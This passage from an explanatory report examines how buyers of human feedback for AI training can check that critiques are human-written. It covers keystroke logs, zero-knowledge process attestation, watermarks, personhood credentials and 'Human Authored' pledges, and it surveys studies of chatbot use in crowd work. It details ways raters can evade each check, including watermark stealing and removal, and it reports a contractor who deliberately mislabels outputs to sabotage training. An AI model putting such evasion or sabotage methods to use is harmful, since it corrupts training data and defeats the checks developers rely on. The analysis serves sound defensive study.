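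They had no real examples of delegation, so they simulated them. Their classifier detected the simulated sessions almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.99, and mistook only one real writing session and one real programming record for delegation. They acknowledge that the simulation partly guarantees this result, because they defined delegation as text arriving in large blocks. They also warn that a test based only on timing would miss delegated text that someone retypes.

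The classifier was much worse at telling people who accepted many suggestions from those who accepted few or none. It identified the second group with an F1 score of only 0.61. Davalos and Zhang welcome this, since many teachers allow AI help and don't want to flag it, but it is a failure for a buyer who bans all AI help. The writers kept 93% of the characters that GPT-3 supplied, so a rater could take much of a critique from a chatbot phrase by phrase without appearing to delegate.

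### Replaying a document

Several companies sell tools that replay how a document was written, showing pauses, deletions and pastes on a timeline. One of them, Cursive Technology, where Thibault works, makes logging tools for classrooms. An honest writer can show the replay if a text detector wrongly flags her work, and a reviewer can use it to ask about a paragraph that appeared all at once.

The reviewer still has to interpret what she sees. A large block of text may come from dictation, a template or work done offline. Davalos and Zhang would let reviewers use a flag to start a conversation about a timeline that both sides can see, but never to settle an accusation. An alert could also sway the reviewer. To study this risk, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, planted fake copy-typing alerts in authentic sessions of Duolingo's online English exam without telling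 the proctors.

Condrey suggests examining what a writer changes as well as how many changes they make. Someone who replaces a claim with a weaker one has probably thought about it, which can't be inferred from correcting "teh" to "the". A system could also interrupt a writer to ask why they chose an example. Both ideas would make copying harder, but Condrey tests neither and expects that no single measure would stop a cheat who adapts to it.

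### The costs of recording

A typing log kept to show who wrote a critique can also reveal medical information about the writer. *Day-to-day variability in naturalistic key-hold duration is associated with self-reported Parkinson's disease* used data from a background program on people's computers. The data contained times and the side of the keyboard but no typed characters, so leaving the text out of a log doesn't remove medical information from it. *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma* studied whether people's phone typing could predict psychiatric problems after a traumatic event. The people in that study had consented to medical research, but a rater who agrees to have their typing recorded has not.

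Condrey proposes rounding all times to 5 milliseconds. This would blur the fine motor differences that help identify a typist, while leaving pauses of a second or more almost unchanged. He modelled the privacy gain but did not measure it. Rounding also doesn't protect the privacy of the revisions, which are the most useful evidence against copying. A full revision log would still contain every sentence the writer deleted.

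Some people can't produce a normal keystroke record. Dictation leaves no keystrokes, and when someone types with eye movements or a switch, the time between keystrokes mostly reflects the device. Stiff or painful hands can produce long, irregular gaps that look like pauses for thought. Writers in a second language pause to find words, and Condrey warns that this could make even their copying look like composition. He recommends comparing each person with their own baseline and offering another way to show authorship, such as a spoken defence of the work. He also cites a study of writing assessments that found negligible differences in error rates between most demographic groups and a small difference by gender, but this doesn't establish whether error rates are similar for people with disabilities.

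Even a perfect keystroke log can't show whether a writer is copying from a phone beside the keyboard, so organisations that need more certainty add other surveillance. Duolingo's *A test center could never make cheating this difficult* describes combining keystroke tracking with two cameras, screen recording and human proctors. Hao, who works for the testing organisation ETS, considers process records a robust complement to text detectors in high-stakes exams, where such controls are normal. But an exam lasts a few hours, whereas a rater may work every day, often at home, and his employer could use the same log to see how fast he types and when he takes a break. Condrey argues that writers should be free to decline recording without penalty, but a contractor who depends on the next batch of tasks may not feel free to refuse.

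## Signed records, watermarks, credentials and pledges

Cryptography can block some of the ways a rater could falsify a keystroke log on his own computer. It can also put a hidden mark in the text that chatbots produce, or prove that an account belongs to a real person. Where no proof is available, the buyer can ask the rater for a signed promise. Each method requires the buyer to trust a different party, and a dishonest rater can get around each one in a different way.

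### Signatures and provenance records

To sign a text digitally, a writer uses a private key that only she holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. *Witnessd* (Condrey, 2026) gives the example of a signer called Alice, who could have a language model write a document, then invent earlier drafts and sign each one. All the signatures would be valid, so her signature is good evidence that she endorses the text but no evidence that she composed it.

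Content-provenance standards extend signatures to a file's history. The Reuters Institute lists this approach alongside detectors and voluntary declarations. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A C2PA file carries a manifest, a signed list of statements about how the file was made and edited. The manifest includes a hash of the content, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. The signer, often the company that made the camera or editing program, vouches for the statements in the manifest.

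The method works better for photographs than for critiques. A camera can sign an image when its sensor records it, but a text editor can certify only that text was entered, not where it came from. The manifest is also lost when a rater copies text from a signed document into a web form.

### One checkpoint of a writing record

Process attestation tries to supply what a signature lacks, a record showing that the text grew through a particular writing process. In Condrey's zero-knowledge scheme, the writer's own computer produces a checkpoint every 30 seconds:

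1. It hashes the changes to the document since the last checkpoint.
2. It calculates 12 measures of typing behavior, such as how irregular the intervals between keystrokes are, and seals them in a commitment. The commitment hides the values but stops the writer from changing them later.
3. It runs a slow chain of hashes in which every step needs the result of the one before. Extra processors can't speed this up, so a finished chain shows that a minimum amount of time has passed.
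4. It binds the pieces together in a new hash.

The new hash is

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ δᵢ ‖ cᵢ),

where hᵢ₋₁ is the previous checkpoint's hash, δᵢ is the hash of the changes, cᵢ is the commitment, and ‖ means that the program joins them end to end. If the writer later tampered with the fifth checkpoint, its hash would change and no longer match the sixth. The result of the slow chain also serves as the key for a further code over all the evidence, so a forger can't swap out the typing data without redoing the time-consuming part.

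The computer then creates a zero-knowledge proof that the hashes fit together, that the checkpoints are at least 25 seconds apart, that the slow chain is correct at two sampled positions, and that each hidden measure lies within three standard deviations of the population average. The verifier learns only whether the checkpoint passes these checks, and never sees the drafts or the typing data.

The proofs require little computing time or storage. An Apple M3 computer takes 23.4 seconds to prove a one-hour session, which has 120 checkpoints. Each checkpoint's proof is 256 bytes and takes 8.2 milliseconds to check, so the proofs for the whole session total about 30 kilobytes and take about one second to check.

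### Why the forgery probabilities mislead

Condrey puts the chance of forging a one-hour session below 10⁻¹⁴⁸. He starts from a 5.8% chance that a forger passes one checkpoint and raises it to the 120th power. He still gets less than 10⁻¹¹⁸ after allowing for the similarity in a person's typing from one checkpoint to the next.

Multiplying pass rates like this is correct only if the checkpoints are independent. For the slow chain they roughly are, because the scheme samples new positions at every checkpoint. A forger who fakes a tenth of the chain has an 81% chance of passing one checkpoint, which samples two positions, but only about a 10⁻¹¹ chance of getting past all 240 samples in a session. The behavioral test's checkpoints are not independent, because the same forging program produces the data every time. Suppose one forging program in ten imitates human typing well enough to pass every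 checkpoint, and the other nine pass none. The average pass rate is then 10% for each checkpoint and also 10% for the whole session, but multiplying the checkpoint rates would give 10⁻¹²⁰.

In his own tests, Condrey simulated five forgers of increasing skill. The three most skilled passed nearly 100% of both checkpoints and sessions. They only had to keep the 12 measures inside the permitted ranges.

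The 5.8% is doubtful even for the least skilled forger. It appears to be 100% minus the 94.2% accuracy Condrey measured on whole sessions, so it isn't an error rate for single checkpoints. In his table of forgers, the same forger has a 94.2% chance of passing a checkpoint. Neither figure fits the description of this forger, who picks random values within the permitted ranges and should therefore pass the range test every time.

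Multiplying the probabilities also leaves honest writers little chance of passing every checkpoint. If each measure follows a bell curve, it stays within three standard deviations 99.73% of the time, and all 12 do so about 96.8% of the time. Over 120 independent checkpoints, an honest writer's chance of passing them all falls to about 2%. Condrey's calculation assumes that honest writers always pass. A real verifier would have to allow some failures, which would also help forgers.

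Condrey proposes two further tests, which check whether the 12 measures fit together as they do in real people and whether they change over time in a human way. With these added, his simulated forgers pass between 67% and 74% of checkpoints, and he multiplies these rates to get a pass rate below 10⁻¹² for a whole session. But a five-minute critique produces only ten checkpoints, so between 2% and 5% of forged critiques would pass even if every checkpoint were an independent test. Condrey also built all the forgers himself. He recommends that independent attackers try to break the system, with a bounty for anyone who succeeds.

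The slow chain is the strongest part of the scheme, since no forger can finish an hour's chain in much less than an hour. But a computer can run the chain unattended overnight, and a forger with ten computers can run ten chains at once.

None of this addresses copy-typing. Condrey set the permitted ranges using data from 168,000 people copying short phrases, so the ranges fit copyists at least as well as people composing. To catch copyists, he adds a test of how much the writer revised. In data from 143 students, it rejected 4.1% of genuine writers and accepted 6.3% of pure copying. It should accept copyists more often if they deliberately make a few revisions. Condrey also doesn't resolve the case of a writer who composes some passages and pastes in others.

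### Protecting the record from its author

Condrey's Witnessd system is designed to show that keystrokes came from a real keyboard. As the writer types, the program adds delays of 0.5 to 3 milliseconds, too short to notice. It calculates each delay from a secret key, the keystroke's number, the current state of the document and the typing rhythm. A verifier who has the secret key can recalculate the delays and check whether they match. In 30,000 trials, every attempt at forgery failed.

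The proof of this result assumes that the forger doesn't know the key. But a rater who wants to cheat owns the computer that holds it, and Condrey accepts that someone who controls the core of the operating system can read the key and forge a record. Witnessd also compares the keystrokes that leave the keyboard with those that reach the application, which detects a script that types inside the computer. A USB device that poses as a keyboard would presumably appear in both streams and escape this check.

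Condrey wants to make vague doubts harder to sustain, though he doesn't claim to prevent forgery. A sceptic would have to make a specific accusation that an investigator can test, such as that somebody set the clock back between 14:00 and 14:47. This could protect an honest writer accused of backdating her drafts. Condrey acknowledges that it doesn't help with copying. Typing from a second screen requires no break-in, and nothing in the record could refute an accusation that a rater did it.

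Secure hardware makes the record harder to falsify. Some processors contain an enclave, an area whose memory and code even the computer's owner can't alter. *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) runs the recorder inside one. The enclave keeps the signing key, and the processor signs a statement identifying the program running there. The buyer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the rater. Each checkpoint takes slightly longer, at 63 milliseconds compared with 51 outside the enclave.

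The enclave protects keystrokes only after they reach it. In the basic version, the writing application sends keystrokes to the enclave, so a rater who controls the application can send invented ones. Only the most secure version, which needs a protected path from the keyboard, can check that the keystrokes came from a physical device. Intel's consumer desktop processors have not included its enclaves since the 12th generation, so many raters who work at home couldn't use the system Condrey tested.

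Condrey's security theorem assumes that at least 64 bits of secret information per checkpoint stay hidden from someone who spies on the processor's timing and memory use. His own rough estimate supports only 33 bits, and he calls the assumption a conjecture that still needs testing.

Even perfect hardware would not rule out copying. In the theorem, a forger succeeds by producing accepted evidence "without genuine human input through the enclave". A rater who retypes a chatbot's critique supplies genuine human input, so he is not a forger under this definition.

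### Watermarks in AI text

A buyer could instead check whether the text carries a chatbot's watermark. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) write in *Overview of PAN 2026* that many AI companies now embed invisible watermarks in their models' output. A company that watermarks text is vouching that its model produced it.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the standard example of a text watermark. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The lists look random and change at every position. The program then slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but over a whole text the model uses more green tokens than chance would produce.

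Someone with the key can count them. If the green list always holds a share γ of the vocabulary, a person who doesn't know the lists will hit a green token about γ of the time. For a text of T tokens, g of them green, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the expected number, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. With γ = 0.5, an unmarked critique of 130 tokens (about 100 words) should have about 65 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 5.7. If a critique of that length has 91, z is 4.56, and fewer than one unmarked text in 100,000 would score that high. A checker who flags texts with a z above 4 would catch this one, with a false positive rate of about one in 30,000. This test is a much better basis for an accusation than a detector that relies on style.

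### What a missing watermark shows

The rater can weaken the watermark by rewording the critique. Each word he changes affects the test at that position and the next, because the next green list depends on that word. If he rewords enough for half of the positions to fall back to chance, the critique has about 78 green tokens and a z of 2.28, well below the threshold. The same rewording would not hide the watermark in a longer text, since 1,000 tokens with the same 60% share of green ones would give a z of 6.3. Like detectors, watermarks are weakest on short texts, which include most critiques.

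Someone passing off AI text as human writing can avoid the watermark by using a model that doesn't add one. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, nobody can make him keep the watermark switched on. The buyer also has to check for each company's watermark separately. A company must run the test for her unless it publishes its key, which would also let cheats edit their text until the watermark disappears.

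Suppose chatbots write 1,000 of 10,000 critiques, 40% of these come from models whose watermarks the buyer can check, and the test detects 90% of those watermarks. The buyer catches 360 AI-written critiques. Of the 9,640 that remain, 640 are still AI-written, or 6.6%, compared with 10% before the test. The test is worth using because it almost never flags human writing, but a missing watermark is only slight evidence that a person wrote the text.

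### Spoofed and innocent marks

A watermark doesn't prove that the rater cheated, either, because someone could forge one to frame an honest rater. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) queried watermarked models and inferred enough of their hidden rules to both forge and remove watermarks. This cost less than $50, and the average success rate was above 80%.

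Honest raters' critiques can also end up watermarked by accident. If a rater writes a critique and has a chatbot translate it, the translation carries the chatbot's watermark. A critique that quotes the chatbot's answer at length also contains its green tokens. The buyer can remove quotations before testing, but she can't separate a translation from its watermark.

In 2026, the text forensics competition PAN introduced a task in which participants add a watermark to an existing text, including one that a person wrote. The organisers then alter the text automatically, in ways the participants don't know in advance, and the participants use their programs to look for the watermark. Bevendorff and colleagues point out that such watermarks could authenticate any kind of text. A certifier could mark the critiques it has approved, and the mark would show where a critique came from even after someone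 copied it out of its file. But the mark could be no more reliable than the check the certifier carried out before adding it.

### Legal duties to mark AI text

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide text-generating systems to make their output identifiable through machine-readable marks, as far as technically feasible. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later deadline for systems already on the market. The requirement doesn't cover AI that only assists with standard editing or leaves the input substantially unchanged. A separate rule requires people who publish AI text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. That rule doesn't cover a critique that a rater sends privately to a developer.

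Since 1 September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry both a visible label and a label in the file's metadata. Pasting text into a form removes the metadata, and users can ask a provider for text without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text.

These laws should make marks more common. But they place the main duty on AI providers, and a rater who wants unmarked text needs only one model whose provider ignores the law or whose mark he can remove.

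### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which certify that an account belongs to a person but not that a person wrote its text. The issuer first checks each applicant, for example with an official document or a body scan, so that nobody gets two credentials. The applicant's phone then creates a secret key, and the issuer adds the matching public key to a list. When the applicant opens an account on a website, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds the secret key for one of the listed public keys, without revealing which one.

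That proof alone would let one person open any number of accounts. The phone therefore also calculates a pseudonym from its secret and the name of the website. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on a given site, so the site can refuse a second account. Another site gets a different pseudonym, and the sites can't match the two, even if they cooperate with each other and the issuer. Adler and colleagues call this property unlinkable pseudonymity.

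Each person is limited to one credential per issuer, so one person may be able to open three accounts on a rating platform that accepts credentials from three issuers. Unlinkability also has a disadvantage for buyers, because a platform that bans someone for cheating can't warn other platforms about them.

The largest deployment built for this purpose is World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's irises, and the system compares the resulting code with those of everyone already enrolled. World had verified more than ten million people by mid-2025. Every European Union member state must offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. These wallets can confirm a single fact about the holder, such as that they are an adult, but they aren't automatically personhood credentials in Adler and colleagues' sense. In 2024 a group of cryptographers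 objected that the signatures planned for the wallets would let websites link a holder's visits.

A credential proves that a real person enrolled, but that person may have since lent or sold it. Press reports in 2023 described a black market in World credentials, with buyers in China paying people in other countries to enrol. If a credential costs $30 and each rating account pays $20 an hour, someone who buys 20 credentials and has chatbots do the rating recovers the $600 after the accounts have logged a combined 30 hours of paid work.

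Issuers can make credentials expire or require a face scan at each use. This deters people from selling their credentials but makes the system more intrusive, and it does little to stop a willing accomplice, who can scan his face whenever the buyer asks. Adler and colleagues also want people to be able to authorise AI agents to act for them, so that websites can verify that a real person authorised the agent. That is enough for many websites, but a buyer of human critiques could receive a valid credential with a text that no person has read.

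### Certification marks for books

Book publishers have mostly given up on proving that a person wrote a book. According to BNN Bloomberg's *How Canadian publishers are pushing back against AI* (2026), some Canadian publishers rely on trust because no sure test exists. Writers' organisations in three countries now let authors print a "Human Authored" logo on their books if they declare that they wrote them themselves.

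The Authors Guild started the American scheme in January 2025 for its own members. In March 2026 it opened the scheme to other authors with books published in the United States, who pay $10 per title. By then more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. The Society of Authors launched the British scheme in March 2026. *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026) reports that it had more than 1,400 authors and 2,000 books after six months.

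To have a book certified as human-written, an author signs a licence agreement with the Authors Guild stating that the text contains no more than a very small amount of AI-generated material. Authors may use AI to correct spelling but not to rewrite whole sentences. Nobody at the Guild reads the book to check who wrote it. Literary Hub mentions "third party verification", but according to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, an outside company verifies only the author's identity. The Guild limits how many new titles an author can register in a year, gives each title a number, and asks the public to report misuse.

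The Guild enforces the mark through the law. An author who lies has broken the licence, infringed the trademark and may have defrauded readers. An author who prints the logo without registering also infringes the trademark. The Guild can demand that retailers withdraw the book, and it can sue for damages.

The Writers' Union of Canada launched its program in November 2026 with the British and American organisations. John Degen, who worked on the program, reports in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), on the blog The Book (and Bird) Room, that close to 100 authors had registered by the next morning. The program is open only to members, for books published since 2020. For now, it accepts only books with a single author, according to the Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The author signs a legal declaration that the text is her own intellectual creation and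 that no AI model produced it. The union won't advise on individual books, so she has to decide herself whether hers qualifies.

The shared logo means slightly different things in the two countries. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* permits generative AI for research, brainstorming, outlining and any other use that doesn't generate text. The Guild accepts only very high-level AI outlines, and considers using AI to develop plot and characters to be outside the spirit of the mark. An author who writes every sentence of a novel from a chatbot's detailed outline may therefore meet the Canadian rule on AI use but not the American one. The Canadian mark mostly concerns who wrote the text, although the author must also declare that the book results from her own skill and judgment.

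### Whether accountability can replace proof

Critics say such schemes rest on an honor system. The Guild replies that publishing has always worked this way. An author who signs a book contract promises that the book is original and that its facts are accurate to the best of her knowledge. No publisher verifies these statements before signing, relying instead on the author's legal liability if they are false. Degen offers a less legalistic defence, writing that his declaration "is not about proof. It's about a promise", though he adds that he has years of drafts to back it up.

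The Guild's argument is good for books, because an author has a reputation and a career to lose. Her book also stays on sale for years, while readers, editors and rivals examine it. A false declaration gives the injured party grounds to sue, and a lawsuit can uncover drafts, messages and chatbot histories that a detector has no access to. But the threat of punishment works only if liars risk getting caught. The Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text, so a careful liar who tells no one about his chatbot use has little to fear.

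The argument is weaker for critiques. Suppose a chatbot saves a rater ten minutes on a critique, worth $5, and losing the job would cost him $2,000. On average, he gains by secretly using it if his chance of getting caught is below one in 400. Only a few people will read the critique, and none of them knows his style or will ask for drafts. The buyer could claim damages, but she would struggle to show what one such critique cost her, and a contractor could seldom pay much.

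A signed declaration is still cheap and useful. It removes the excuse that the rater didn't know the rules, and the buyer can require him to keep his drafts and answer questions about them. Unlike a keystroke log, it also establishes that a named person accepts responsibility for the text.

The table below compares the methods on the five claims. "Strong" means a cheat would need a willing accomplice or a technical break-in. "Some" means the method makes the claim more likely to be true, but a determined cheat can get past it. "Declared" means the buyer has only the author's word and any penalty for lying. A dash means the method gives little or no evidence.

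| Method | A person composed it | This person composed it | A person typed it | A real person holds the account | A person endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that judges wording | Some | – | – | – | – |
| Detector that judges ideas | Some | – | – | – | – |
| Authorship verification by style | – | Some, for the wording | – | – | – |
| Keystroke log on the rater's computer | Some | – | Some | – | – |
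| Zero-knowledge process attestation | Some | – | Some | – | – |
| Process attestation in secure hardware with a protected keyboard path | Some | – | Strong | – | – |
| Digital signature or C2PA manifest | – | – | – | Only if someone checked the signer's identity | Strong |
| Watermark found | Some evidence against | – | – | – | – |
| No watermark found | – | – | – | – | – |
| Personhood credential | – | – | – | Strong, unless lent or sold | – |
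| Certification mark or signed pledge | Declared | Declared | – | Strong if the certifier checks identity | Strong |
| Supervised writing with an identity check | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | – |

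## How much human feedback is written with AI

Nobody has published the share of paid feedback that comes from chatbots. The most direct public evidence that some of it does is Cox's report on OpenAI's contractors, published by 404 Media on 22 September 2026. A contractor told him that people use AI "all the time" and that companies frequently let them go for it. Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask whether AI wrote them, and the answer is usually yes. One contractor who had lost the job said they had "needed a little boost" and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

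The reviewers who check this work are not allowed to use detectors, so they rely on cues such as em dashes and very fast work. They are instructed to judge the overall pattern and not to tell raters what looked suspicious, because raters who know the cues can hide their AI use more easily. Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, a company that hires experts to train AI models. Mercor said that its contracts prohibit using language models on projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone confirmed to have used AI. OpenAI declined to comment.

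The contractor who sometimes picked the worst output on purpose poses a different problem. This person had worked for several AI companies and wanted to sabotage the models' training. They doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating results, but Cox quotes them as feeling that they were "getting paid to make AI worse".

None of this evidence shows what share of raters use AI. Cox spoke to four contractors, and dismissals include only the raters whom reviewers flagged. If a project with 10,000 raters correctly dismisses 100 of them for using AI, the total number of users is 100 if the reviewers caught everyone and 1,000 if they caught one in ten. If the reviewers caught every user but also dismissed some innocent raters, the total is below 100.

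An earlier case has the same gap. According to Futurism, documents obtained by the magazine Inc. describe a Scale AI program that supplied training data to Google in 2023 and 2024. Contractors reportedly flooded it with "spam", including gibberish and "GPT-generated thought processes", and many still got paid. Scale AI disputed the story. In a statement quoted in *AI Management* (2025), its spokesperson said the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything went to customers.

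### The 2023 estimates

The best-known figures come from crowd work, in which people do small online tasks for a fixed payment. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) a dollar to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They collected 46 different summaries from 44 workers. To judge whether these were written with AI, they trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and on summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. The classifier was right on 99% of test texts of known origin.

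The classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more than 50% likely to be AI-written, and 15 of them (33%) as more than 98% likely. The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% comes only from the choice of threshold. With so few summaries, the 95% intervals for the two figures together span 20% to 61%.

The researchers also logged keystrokes, which they used to check the classifier. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is only weak evidence that the classifier is accurate, because one that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still label all five as human about one time in twenty. The pasted summaries are better evidence. Workers often paste sentences from the abstract, but 13 of the pasted summaries had little text in common with it. The classifier flagged 10 of those, which the workers had probably pasted from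 a chatbot.

In July, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with just over 160 workers on Prolific. (Two of the coauthors worked for the platform.) The new classifier flagged 33.3% of the summaries. A flagged share has to be corrected for the classifier's errors before it becomes an estimate of AI use. If p is the true share of AI texts, f the false positive rate and m the miss rate, the classifier flags a share

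q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f, so that p = (q − f) / (1 − f − m).

The correction raised the estimate to 35.4%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the values of f and m, which came from clean examples of human and ChatGPT text. A chatbot's summary is harder to detect if the worker edited it or used a different chatbot, so the true rate could be higher.

A larger bias runs in the opposite direction. The researchers chose summarisation because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. Prolific points out that the task made AI seem attractive and was not typical of the questions on its platform.

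Three weeks later the team split 720 Prolific workers into nine groups to see what would reduce AI use. Estimated use was 27.6% among workers who were neither asked to avoid AI nor hindered from using it. It was 15.8% among those who were told not to use ChatGPT and whose page blocked copying and pasting, a 43% reduction that the paper describes as about half. Asking people to summarise "in your own words" made almost no difference.

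The 15.8% figure is less reliable than it looks. In the same group, 9.1% of workers admitted using AI, and the researchers' strictest test caught nobody. That test checked for impossibly fast work and for the blank lines that ChatGPT's website sometimes adds to copied text. Workers who can't paste can't leave those blank lines, so the obstacle removed evidence of AI use along with some of the use. The journal version, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, acknowledges this trade-off. Asking workers afterwards is also unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers caught by the strictest test across the whole experiment admitted using AI.

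### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), measured AI use from workers' ChatGPT histories instead of classifying their answers. The researchers obtained the histories of 408 Prolific workers, along with the start and finish times of 712,930 submissions these workers had made since December 2022. The workers exchanged messages with ChatGPT between the start and finish times of 12,564 submissions. The researchers used a language model to read these exchanges and classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the content requested from the worker. The model classified 7,100 submissions this way, or 1.0% of the total. On a sample of 100, it agreed with a human annotator 88% of the time.

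Yet 68% of the workers had ChatGPT's help on at least one submission. This is consistent with the earlier figure because the average worker made about 1,750 submissions, and a few workers received most of the help. The top 21 had ChatGPT's help on roughly 217 submissions each, while everyone else averaged fewer than seven.

The 1% estimate may be too high or too low. All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of Prolific workers overall, which probably raises the estimate. But three quarters of them also used another chatbot more than once a month, and the study didn't include those conversations. People who had cheated heavily may have been less willing to donate their chats.

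Workers report much less AI use than the logs suggest. In a separate survey of 2,500 workers, 11% said they had ever used AI to help complete a Prolific study, or 14% with a method that hides individual answers by asking only how many statements on a list are true. If the 408 donors are typical of weekly users, at least 43% of all workers should have said yes (68% of 63%). Some were probably hiding their AI use, though someone who consulted ChatGPT once in a thousand surveys could easily forget. Self-reports also vary between surveys. In research described by Stanford GSB, about a third of Prolific participants said they had used language models for open-ended questions.

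The gap between 1% and the 2023 estimates mostly reflects differences in the tasks studied. Sehgal and colleagues covered tasks ranging from money games to opinion polls, whereas the earlier studies covered one writing task that suits chatbots. Sehgal and colleagues recorded the format only of exchanges with ChatGPT, so their data can't be used to calculate a separate rate for writing tasks.

Measured AI use also varies by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people in each group. They flagged participants who copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted using AI. This flagged 8% of participants on Prolific (four people) and 84% on MTurk. The test misses anyone who retypes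 a chatbot's answer, and it may wrongly flag someone who drafts answers in another program. Results also depend heavily on how AI use is defined. A Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45% of participants copied or pasted something, which is at most an upper limit on AI use.

Autonomous agents, which complete surveys without a person, seem to be rarer on most platforms. Zhang and colleagues gave the same tests to respondents on seven platforms. The share that failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk, where respondents were recruited through CloudResearch. Among people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed. If the tests miss no agents, correcting for that rate puts the share of agents at about 4% on Prolific and 40% on MTurk. These estimates may still be too high, since people at home paste text and look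 up answers more freely than people under observation. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study and built the detection tool it used.

| Study | Platform and work | Evidence | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | MTurk, summaries | Classifier | 33–46% of summaries |
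| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | Prolific, summaries | Classifier | 28–35% of summaries |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, 2025 | Prolific, three studies | Keystrokes | About 9% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin, 2025 | Prolific, survey | Pasting and self-reports | 8% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin, 2025 | MTurk, survey | Pasting and self-reports | 84% of participants |
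| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Seven platforms, survey | Tests for AI agents | 6–41% of respondents failed |
| Sehgal and colleagues, 2022–2026 | Prolific, all kinds of study | ChatGPT histories | 1% of submissions |

The share of survey answers written with AI has almost certainly risen since ChatGPT's release. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found significantly more AI-generated answers in surveys from after 2022 than in earlier ones, and a constant false positive rate can't explain that difference. However, Sehgal and colleagues found no upward trend on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026.

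None of these studies measured preference labelling for a major AI developer, and no public estimate for that work seems to exist. Writing a critique resembles the summarisation task, because a rater can paste in a text and get back a usable paragraph, so the 2023 estimates are more relevant to critiques than the 1% figure is. But developers' contractors are explicitly banned from using AI, may lose a well-paid job if they do, and have their work checked for it by reviewers. Anything from about 1% to about a third seems possible, and a buyer can't know the rate without measuring it.

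Researchers who notice AI-written answers don't always exclude them from their datasets. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers for free-text answers, often to evaluate or train models. Forty-four had noticed AI-written answers. Of these researchers, 25 excluded the answers, but six reported including them without special treatment. Only five had used an automated detector. Most relied on writing style and fast completion, much as OpenAI's reviewers do.

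### Why raters use AI

A fixed payment per task rewards speed. A worker paid $1 on MTurk for a four-minute summary earns $15 an hour, or $30 an hour if a chatbot cuts the time to two minutes. In the 2023 experiment on Prolific, workers who admitted using AI took only 22% less time, which would raise their hourly pay by about 28%. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference was not statistically significant. Fast work is therefore a poor sign of AI use. The slower workers may have wanted to save effort or to write better. According to Stanford GSB, people most often said they used AI because they needed help expressing their thoughts.

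Raters on hourly pay often have time limits. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, whose median wage was $15 an hour. More than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Both organisations campaign on these issues and the sample is small, so the percentages may not be typical. A Guardian article quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) describes a rater of Google's AI whose time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more.

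The union's report also lists unclear evaluation criteria among workers' complaints. A rater who doesn't know the subject, or can't tell what the rubric wants, has reason to ask a chatbot, especially with a timer running. He may also worry about working either too slowly or too fast. In a Bloomberg article that Fortune (2023) republished, raters of Google's Bard chatbot said that an automated system flagged them for working too slowly, which Google disputed. OpenAI's reviewers treat very fast work as a sign of AI use.

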